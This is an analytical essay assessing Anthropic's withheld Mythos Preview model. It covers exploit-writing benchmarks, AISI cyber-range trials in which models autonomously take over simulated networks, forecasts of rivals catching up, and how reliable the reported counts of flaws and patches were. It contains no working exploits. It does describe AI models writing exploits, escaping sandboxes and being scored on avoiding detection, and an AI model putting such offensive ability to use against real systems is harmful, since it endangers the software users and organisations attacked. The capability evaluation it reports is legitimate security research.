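Anthropic had its own evidence that public models could find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6 and that all were genuine. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In June, Epoch AI similarly judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and it saw a clear jump from Mythos Preview only in writing exploits. It judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably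 lay in raising fewer false alarms and picking out the flaws that mattered.

Part of Anthropic's case for withholding the model therefore fails. A capable attacker with Opus 4.6 and a good system around it could already look for many of the same flaws, so defenders' head start on those flaws was shorter than Anthropic suggested, or already gone. Fort worried that talk of an exclusive model would discourage organisations from using tools already available to them. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented its findings, since defenders who waited for access to Mythos Preview would have wasted time.

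The rest of the case depends on exploits. An attack needs both a flaw and an exploit for it, so whichever is scarcer limits the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group can find 20 promising flaws a month with public models, but its one expert can write only two exploits. A better tool for finding flaws would leave the group at two attacks a month. A model that could write exploits for half of the flaws would raise that to ten. If the ability to find flaws was common in April and the ability to write exploits was not, Anthropic was withholding the ability that attackers lacked.

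Public models could also help write exploits. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* notes that FreeBSD published its fix on 26 March, and that by 29 March an outside group, Calif.io, had used Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits for the flaw in about four hours. The blog accuses Anthropic of not mentioning this, but Carlini and colleagues do refer to an outside company's exploit, adding that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did less to stop experts, who could supply that guidance, than to stop people who had no expert help or wanted to attack many targets at once.

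Fort also argued that defenders need reliable discovery and repair far more often than they need exploits. He meant this as a point against relying on Mythos Preview, but it also means that withholding the model harms defenders less. Those outside Project Glasswing could do much of their work with public models, while attackers would go without the exploit-writing ability they would have valued most.

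Outsiders lost something when Anthropic withheld the model, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent it is. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unusable, since the operating system has a protection that normally blocks such attacks. They learned that the protection did not cover the vulnerable function only by trying to exploit the flaw. Maintainers as overloaded as Stenberg's team could benefit more from help deciding which reports to handle first than from another list of bugs.

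If the public can already use models to search for flaws, a developer has little reason to withhold that ability and should concentrate on blocking exploit-writing. Anthropic's plan for general release leaned toward this approach, but in April the company did not yet trust its safeguards to block exploit-writing. How much that justified withholding Mythos Preview depends on how much better it was at writing exploits than the models already on sale.

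## How large the advance in hacking ability was

Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos Preview wrote exploits far better than earlier models came from tests on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mozilla has since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and gained a lesser degree of control over the program in another 29 attempts.

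*Section 3*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that the test consisted of 50 crashes with five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in total. Mythos Preview's 181 successes therefore amount to a success rate of about 72%, compared with about 1% at most for Opus 4.6. But those successes did not each involve a different flaw. If the model could reuse the same easy flaw in many attempts, a few flaws could account for most of the total.

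### The missing sandbox

Anthropic's test left out Firefox's sandbox and its other layers of protection, which is why Marcus called the result a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. Firefox runs websites' code in the sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who exploits the JavaScript engine needs another exploit to get out.

Carlini and colleagues had disclosed the missing sandbox, but only in a footnote. Anthropic had been more forthcoming about the earlier test of Opus 4.6. It said then that Firefox's other defences would have been effective against these exploits, but that flaws which let an attacker escape the sandbox are "not unheard of". Anthropic would have drawn less criticism if it had included the same explanation in the main text of the April post.

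Marcus was right that nobody could have used the 181 exploits alone to take over an ordinary Firefox user's computer. But the missing sandbox cannot explain the difference between the two models, because Opus 4.6 was also tested without one and still failed almost every time. Anthropic turned the experiment into a formal benchmark only after the Opus 4.6 attempts, as hugobowne notes in *Firefox 147*, so the two models' test conditions may not have matched exactly. Any mismatch seems unlikely to explain a rise in the success rate from 1% to 72%.

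Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview once combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Such an attack would answer Marcus directly, but in April they kept the details secret and offered only a cryptographic commitment.

### Counting crashes or counting takeovers

Sceptics could also point to CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview had improved much less. It covers 1,507 old flaws in open-source software. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, described a gain of sixteen percentage points, which matches the one on CyberGym, as "solid incremental progress".

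The gain is hard to interpret because the test had little room left for improvement. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to work from, so a perfect model would score around 95%. Mythos Preview closed more than half of the gap between Opus 4.6's original score and that ceiling. Anthropic later raised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which cuts the gain to nine points.

CyberGym is also a poor measure of the danger, because a crash falls far short of a working exploit. Anthropic has another test that measures both crashes and exploits. The company gives its models one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program, across about a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash from one to five. A grade of five means complete control of the program.

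Opus 4.6 produced between 250 and 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one at grade three. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two lowest grades, a handful at grades three and four, and ten at grade five (complete takeover), all in fully patched software. It produced a little over twice as many crashes as its predecessor and was the only one of the two to achieve complete takeovers, though it did so in only about one attempt in 700.

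### AISI's trial in April

Those were all Anthropic's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed outside measurements, using two kinds of task. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI described this as continued improvement.

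AISI saw a larger change on its cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

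The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model also was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

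Mythos Preview failed to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Small gains in reliability on each step greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack, so six extra steps out of 32 can be a larger advance than it sounds. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would complete the attack in about three of ten attempts. At 98.4%, it would succeed in about six of ten.

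### A newer version, and the comparison with GPT-5.5

AISI first tested an early version of the model, taken from partway through its development. Epoch AI distinguishes this version from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. The best independent evidence available in April therefore understated the hacking ability of the partners' version.

AISI later got access to the newer version and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also come out in April.

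| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

GPT-5.5 tied with the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. This supported the sceptics' argument that OpenAI had released an equally capable model without catastrophe. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better, but ten attempts are too few to separate two models reliably. If both had a true success rate of 45%, each would have about a one-in-four chance of a result at least as far from the average as the one it got. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive, because only the newer Mythos Preview had ever completed that test.

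Many tests were also too easy to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, so the two may differ a great deal in ability even where their scores match. AISI has a set of shorter tasks, and it estimates that only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI had limited how much text the models could process on each task, and when it removed the limit, GPT-5.5 completed the sixth on every attempt too.

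AISI uses the same tasks to track progress over time, by estimating how long a task, in expert hours, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI had too few long tasks to say by how much, or whether the two models marked a lasting change in the pace of progress.

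### Two harder tests

By late May, researchers had published two benchmarks hard enough to show a difference. Both measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome and Edge browsers. The model being tested gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. A program then checks how much control the model has gained, on a scale of 16 abilities. The highest is running any code the attacker chooses, which in a browser would mean control of a whole tab but not yet of the computer.

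Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it on any flaw under the same conditions, though one rival reached it on two when guided by its developer's private software. Unlike the Firefox test, ExploitBench leaves V8's inner sandbox switched on, so this result partly answers Marcus's objection.

Lee's analysis of one case makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview got all of its results from memorized exploits, which was a possibility because the flaws were old. In that case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

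ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions developed it, with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models had two hours for each flaw, with protective features switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The figures rise to 226 and 36 if they include attempts in which the model broke in through a different flaw from the one it was given.

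Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%, but the benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker this kind of control. If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the usable flaws and Opus 4.6 under 3%.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts | Anthropic |
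| CyberGym | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% | Anthropic |
| The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps (first version tested) | AISI |
| ExploitBench | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws | Anthropic |

Anthropic worked with the developers of both new benchmarks to measure Mythos Preview, and ran the tests of its own models itself. Outsiders without access could hardly have run them. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them.

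Mythos Preview's lead was smaller in another test that Cheng and colleagues reported. In a simulation, models tried to steal money from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. The test covered only 12 contracts, and much of the lead came from Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all of them.

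### Seven months ahead of the trend

In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the argument by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into a single index that puts models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, on which a model this good would have arrived around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Both estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5, so they overlap slightly.

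If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model seven months ahead of schedule can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as expected (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). At the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval, the figure would be 1.6 and 6.8 times. This calculation combines two different measures of progress, so it is only a rough illustration.

Marcus called the model only "incrementally better" in April, but he was describing it as a whole, while Epoch AI's index covers only hacking. A model can be close to the trend in general ability and far above it in one skill. On exploit-writing, his description fits the bottom of Epoch AI's interval but not its central estimate. He also wrote before anyone had published the harder benchmarks, when the available scores understated the advance.

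The index relies partly on Anthropic's own testing. Epoch AI says that much of the improvement comes from large gains on four sets of tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart-contract benchmark and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, so AISI's ranges are an important check. The index may give them too little weight, because it omits the newer version's result on Cooling Tower, a test that no other model had passed. Epoch AI could not include that result because AISI did not publish the version's average progress on the test.

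Epoch AI was less sure about the advance in finding flaws. This was partly because the number of serious published flaws had risen sharply, and it could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on the search.

### OpenAI's models in September and December

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench. This score may not be comparable with Mythos Preview's, which came from exploiting 21 of 41 flaws, so the apparent doubling in less than four months may be misleading. The security company MindFort describes the version that GPT-6 Astra passed as a set of 20 flaws in released copies of Chrome.

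*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the technology company noze, reports that the model of that name scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview. If OpenAI kept to the original two-hour limit, the ExploitGym comparison is more useful, and it puts GPT-6 Astra well ahead.

Outside testing at first found a limit to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this success did not extend to fully hardened targets, meaning ones with strong defences throughout. The model also avoided detection only about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% against 51%.

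On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened network called Zero Energy. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had deliberately built a weak route into The Last Ones but left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer as a test.

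| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A dozen runs without a failure rule out a low success rate, though they do not prove that a model never fails. A model with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03). AISI also saw both models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

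The test still left out much of what a real attacker would face. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A set-up mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without passwords. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. These conditions may also explain why AISI's result looks more alarming than Irregular's.

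AISI described a "rapid advance" since April, and the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". OpenAI's definition allows a model to receive that rating for planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by urging organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

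AISI has not reported a test of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so its performance there is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released three months after the Mythos announcement, failed Zero Energy on every attempt. Despite the alarm in April, Mythos Preview was therefore probably some way short of what the best models could do by the end of the year.

### The forecast that others would catch up

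In April, Logan Graham forecast that other companies would have comparable models in October 2026 at the earliest. According to the writer Goryachev, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, 150 days after the Mythos announcement, and soon offered it to ordinary paying subscribers. Anthropic's May forecast of six to 12 months was also too late, by at least eleven weeks. Jack Clark, who spoke of a few months, came closest.

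Anthropic was therefore right that it would not remain the only company with this ability, and OpenAI caught up so quickly that it is hard to accuse Anthropic of inventing the urgency. But this also meant that Anthropic's head start was shorter than it had said. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.5 was from the start only about four months behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on 4 September, so the release did not necessarily end defenders' head start. Open-weight models were the greater threat to that head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

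The leading open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, but on The Last Ones it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly hindered AISI's testers.

By June, anyone could download a model roughly as good at hacking as Anthropic's best model from before the jump in exploit-writing. If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been expected between August and November 2026, well before the 2027 or 2028 that Clark's remarks implied. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would make as large a jump on the same schedule.

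## Whether the thousands of reported flaws were real

When Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports, and the rest of the total was a projection. Later checks suggest that most of the flaws were real but the model had rated many too severely.

### The 198 reports

The experts hired by Carlini and colleagues agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports, and came within one level of it in 98%. The team calculated that if the experts agreed as often about the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones, but acknowledged that they could not be certain of this.

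Outsiders could not check the projection, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret. Tom's Hardware complained in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claims of thousands of flaws "rely on just 198 manual reviews".

The main problem with the 89% agreement rate is how Anthropic selected the 198 reports. It sent the experts the ones it considered most severe, and those may also have been the clearest cases. If it had picked them at random, the true rate would probably lie within about five percentage points of 89%, so the small sample is a lesser problem.

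Schneier on Security called the 89% "impressive, but incomplete", because nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model had flagged sound code. The 98% figure means that only about four of the 198 ratings were more than one level off, so either the experts rejected very few reports as false or Anthropic left the rejected ones out of the calculation.

### How Anthropic got to nearly 3,900

On 22 May, Anthropic published a much larger count, from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

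| Stage | Number | Share of checked reports |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | – |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little itself. The checkers reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. The firms were not wholly independent because Anthropic had hired them, but the checkers rejected or downgraded 658 of the 1,752 reports, so they were evidently willing to disagree with the model's findings.

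Anthropic then assumed that the unchecked reports would prove correct at the same rate as the checked ones. Multiplying 6,202 by 62.4% gives about 3,870, which Anthropic described as "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. People had confirmed 1,094 of them, and the other 2,780 or so were expected among the 4,450 reports that nobody had assessed.

If the 1,752 checked reports were a random sample, chance would shift the estimated total by only about 100 either way. How the reports were chosen could matter far more. Suppose the checkers began with the flaws the model had rated critical. A critical flaw has to drop two levels before it stops counting as serious, while a high one has to drop only one. The unchecked reports would then be confirmed as serious less often than the checked ones, and Anthropic's estimate would be too high.

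The table gives the total for different success rates among the 4,450 unchecked reports.

| Unchecked reports that prove real and serious | Total serious flaws |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,984 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | 3,873 |
| 80% | 4,654 |

Even if the unchecked reports held up only a third as often as the checked ones, the reports would still include about 2,000 real, serious flaws in open-source software alone. It is therefore fairly safe to say "thousands," but not "nearly 3,900."

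Later reviews give some reassurance that Anthropic had not sent outside firms its best reports first. According to Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 94.2% of them valid. The equivalent rate in May, for flaws of every severity, was 90.8%. If the best reports had gone first, the rate would probably have fallen as the firms worked through the list. But newer Claude models had added findings since May, which makes the two rates harder to compare, and the firms had still reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates.

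### Why 89% and 62.4% measure different things

The April and May figures measure different things, so the drop from 89% to 62.4% does not show that the model became less accurate. The April figure is the share of reports on which experts chose exactly the same severity as the model, while the May figure is the share of reports rated high or critical that turned out to be both real and serious. If the model rated a flaw critical and an expert rated it high, the report counted as a disagreement in April and as a success in May. A false report lowered the May figure but may not have been counted in the April one.

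Leaving out the false reports raises the May figure to 69% (1,094 of 1,587). That is still well below 89%, even though the 89% measures exact agreement, which is a stricter test. If experts agree exactly with 89% of the model's high and critical ratings, then at least 89% of those flaws are serious.

The two figures could still be consistent if the April sample contained many flaws that the model had rated low or medium. Experts disagreed with the model on about 22 of the 198 reports. At the May downgrade rate of 31%, about 70 reports rated high or critical would account for all 22 disagreements. The other 128 or so would have to be less severe, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's practice of sending experts the most severe ones. More likely, the April reports were an easier batch or the checkers in May were stricter. In either case, the 89% was a poor guide to the thousands of reports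 not yet checked.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security data company VulnCheck, has followed these figures since April. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic published severity ratings without the CVSS metrics behind them. CVSS is a standard scoring system based on set questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Without the answers, outsiders cannot tell why the model's ratings tended to be high, or whether the model, the firms and the maintainers used the same scale.

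### What the maintainers thought

Maintainers judged the findings more harshly than the firms did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore gave a high or critical rating to at most 56% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

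Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work. If 56% is the right rate, and 90.6% of the 6,202 reports from May describe real flaws, about 3,150 of them are serious. This is only a rough check, because maintainers mostly rate the flaws they have accepted and published. Curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities the model had labeled confirmed.

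The published record supports the same conclusion. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Garrity later counted 300 flaws that Anthropic or Project Glasswing had found. Of these, 39 were critical and 141 were high severity, together 60% of the total.

Attackers have used very few of the flaws, but that is normal. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for published flaws in general.

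### Real but not new

Anthropic's definition of a real flaw is broad. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate of valid findings includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Some of these unfixed flaws are in code that an attacker could not normally reach. Anthropic calls the number of valid findings only "one proxy for impact" and warns that the firms may have misjudged some cases.

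By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) asked how the share of valid findings could have risen at the same time. Part of the answer is that a duplicate is a real flaw that Anthropic had already listed under another entry. A withdrawn entry may be a false alarm, a known issue or a report that Anthropic edited and listed again.

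Duplicates distort the totals more than the rate. They make up about 22% of the ledger. At that share, the nearly 3,900 serious flaws from May would fall to about 3,000. The May figure may contain fewer duplicates because it is based on reports that people had checked, while Anthropic sent most of the reports on the November dashboard to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November after finding how many reports were duplicates.

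### The partners' totals

Most of the flaws Anthropic has announced are in the partners' own software, where outsiders can see much less.

| Total | Published | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|
| 271 flaws in Firefox, 180 of them high | April and May | Mozilla, which published the fixes |
| 2,000 flaws at Cloudflare, 400 of them high or critical | May | Cloudflare's own staff |
| Over 10,000 high or critical flaws across all partners | May | Anthropic gave no outside check |
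| 129,000 flaws of any severity across some partners | October | The partners, in answers to a survey |

Mozilla has given the fullest account. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. When Mozilla announced the flaws, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had suggested that many were probably minor, because Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three. Those three came from earlier work and were not among the 271. Mozilla normally bundles flaws found by its own staff, and had put 316 such flaws, from several sources, into three public entries.

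Mozilla also made a dozen of the bug reports public months earlier than usual. One describes a 20-year-old mistake in code that transforms documents, and another describes a table with so many rows that a counter overflows. Several describe escapes from the browser's sandbox.

Mozilla's engineers give a flaw a high rating when they see certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that a determined attacker might find a use for it. They generally don't write an exploit to check. Mozilla's figures are therefore good evidence of 271 real mistakes that were worth fixing, but weaker evidence of how many could have harmed a user.

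Anthropic reported in its post that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 flaws, and that Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), published four days earlier, gives no total. It explains that the company ran the model on more than fifty of its code repositories and had a separate AI agent try to disprove each finding. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare's staff handled the results under their usual procedure for vulnerabilities.

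The company had set up its system to over-report flaws so that it would miss fewer. The company found Mythos Preview's reports clearer and less hedged than those of other models, and they often came with working proof. This supports the claim of few false alarms, but the false-alarm rate remains unpublished.

Anthropic did not make clear who had found the more than 10,000 flaws. In one sentence of its May post it credited them to itself and about 50 partners together, and in another to the partners alone. Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners would be an average of about 200 each, which fits Anthropic's statement that most had found hundreds. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but saw "something fishy about the data", and thought it a big problem that Anthropic would not release the details.

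By October Anthropic was reporting far larger totals. It said partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its open-source work had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. The partners' number came from a survey that only some of them had answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That would be right only if the partners who answered accounted for no more than a fifth of the flaws all partners had verified. But partners with impressive results may have been the most willing to answer, in which case the rest would add much less than Anthropic expected.

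### The rise in published flaws

Software makers record the flaws they disclose in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI counted the entries rated high or critical in severity from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The total was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

The rise continued over the summer. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious entries in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement was about 490.

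A company's public entries about flaws in its own products are better evidence than a partner's private total, because a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw and publish it. They are only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, since they seldom show which tool found the flaw. By November, VulnCheck could trace 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. That count excludes flaws that partners found with the model and published under their own names.

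The published entries are also far fewer than the 33,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported in October. Some of the difference is expected, because companies publish flaws weeks or months after finding them and often publish nothing about software that runs only on their own servers. A single entry can also cover many flaws, as with Mozilla's three entries for 316 flaws.

Other practices also raise the count. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project began numbering its own flaws in 2024 and has since created entries for thousands of routine fixes. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the number of published entries began growing faster in October 2022. Poleg notes in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* that the monthly counts began to climb in February and March, before Anthropic announced the model.

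### More money for the search

Even a rise that began on the day of the announcement would not show that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10,000 a month and finds ten serious flaws. If free credits raise its spending to $36,200 a month, it will find about 36 with the same model at the same cost per flaw. That is a rise of roughly 262% without any improvement in the model. In practice the company would need to spend more than $36,200 to find that many, because the easiest flaws run out first.

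Epoch AI was unsure how much of the rise to credit to the model, because Anthropic had also given out free credits and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, had brought new spending. Epoch AI adds that the publicity may have led more people to look for flaws. VulnCheck attributed the surge it saw in the spring to new AI models in general.

Mozilla's experience comes closest to a comparison of models. Its engineers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, after they began working with Claude Opus 4.6. In April they fixed 423. Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of these, and other models in the same automated system found fewer than 40. Mozilla reports that better models improved every stage of the process, from finding a bug to explaining its effects.

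Mozilla credits its improved methods as well as the models, and it has not published how much computing each model used. Cloudflare found that other leading models, run through its own system, caught "a fair number" of the same bugs. To tell how much of the results came from the model rather than from spending, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to tell the best models apart.

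## Whether limited access helped defenders

The head start was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws, which remain dangerous until someone fixes them. Before rivals caught up, defenders had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software, though companies repairing their own code did better.

### How many flaws people fixed

Anthropic estimated that by 22 May it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers. Maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

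Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. Anthropic added that most of its reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, and that it was missing some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it conceded that the low number of patches reflected "a genuine problem", because its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

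The deadline explains less as time passes. A member of a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's counts for flaws of every severity on 22 May. Anthropic published updated counts for 2 November, which by then included flaws found by newer Claude models.

| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
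| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched just under 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is smaller because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an outside check will be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, so most of them were not ignoring Anthropic.

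Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Other people can still find a flaw while Anthropic holds it back. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

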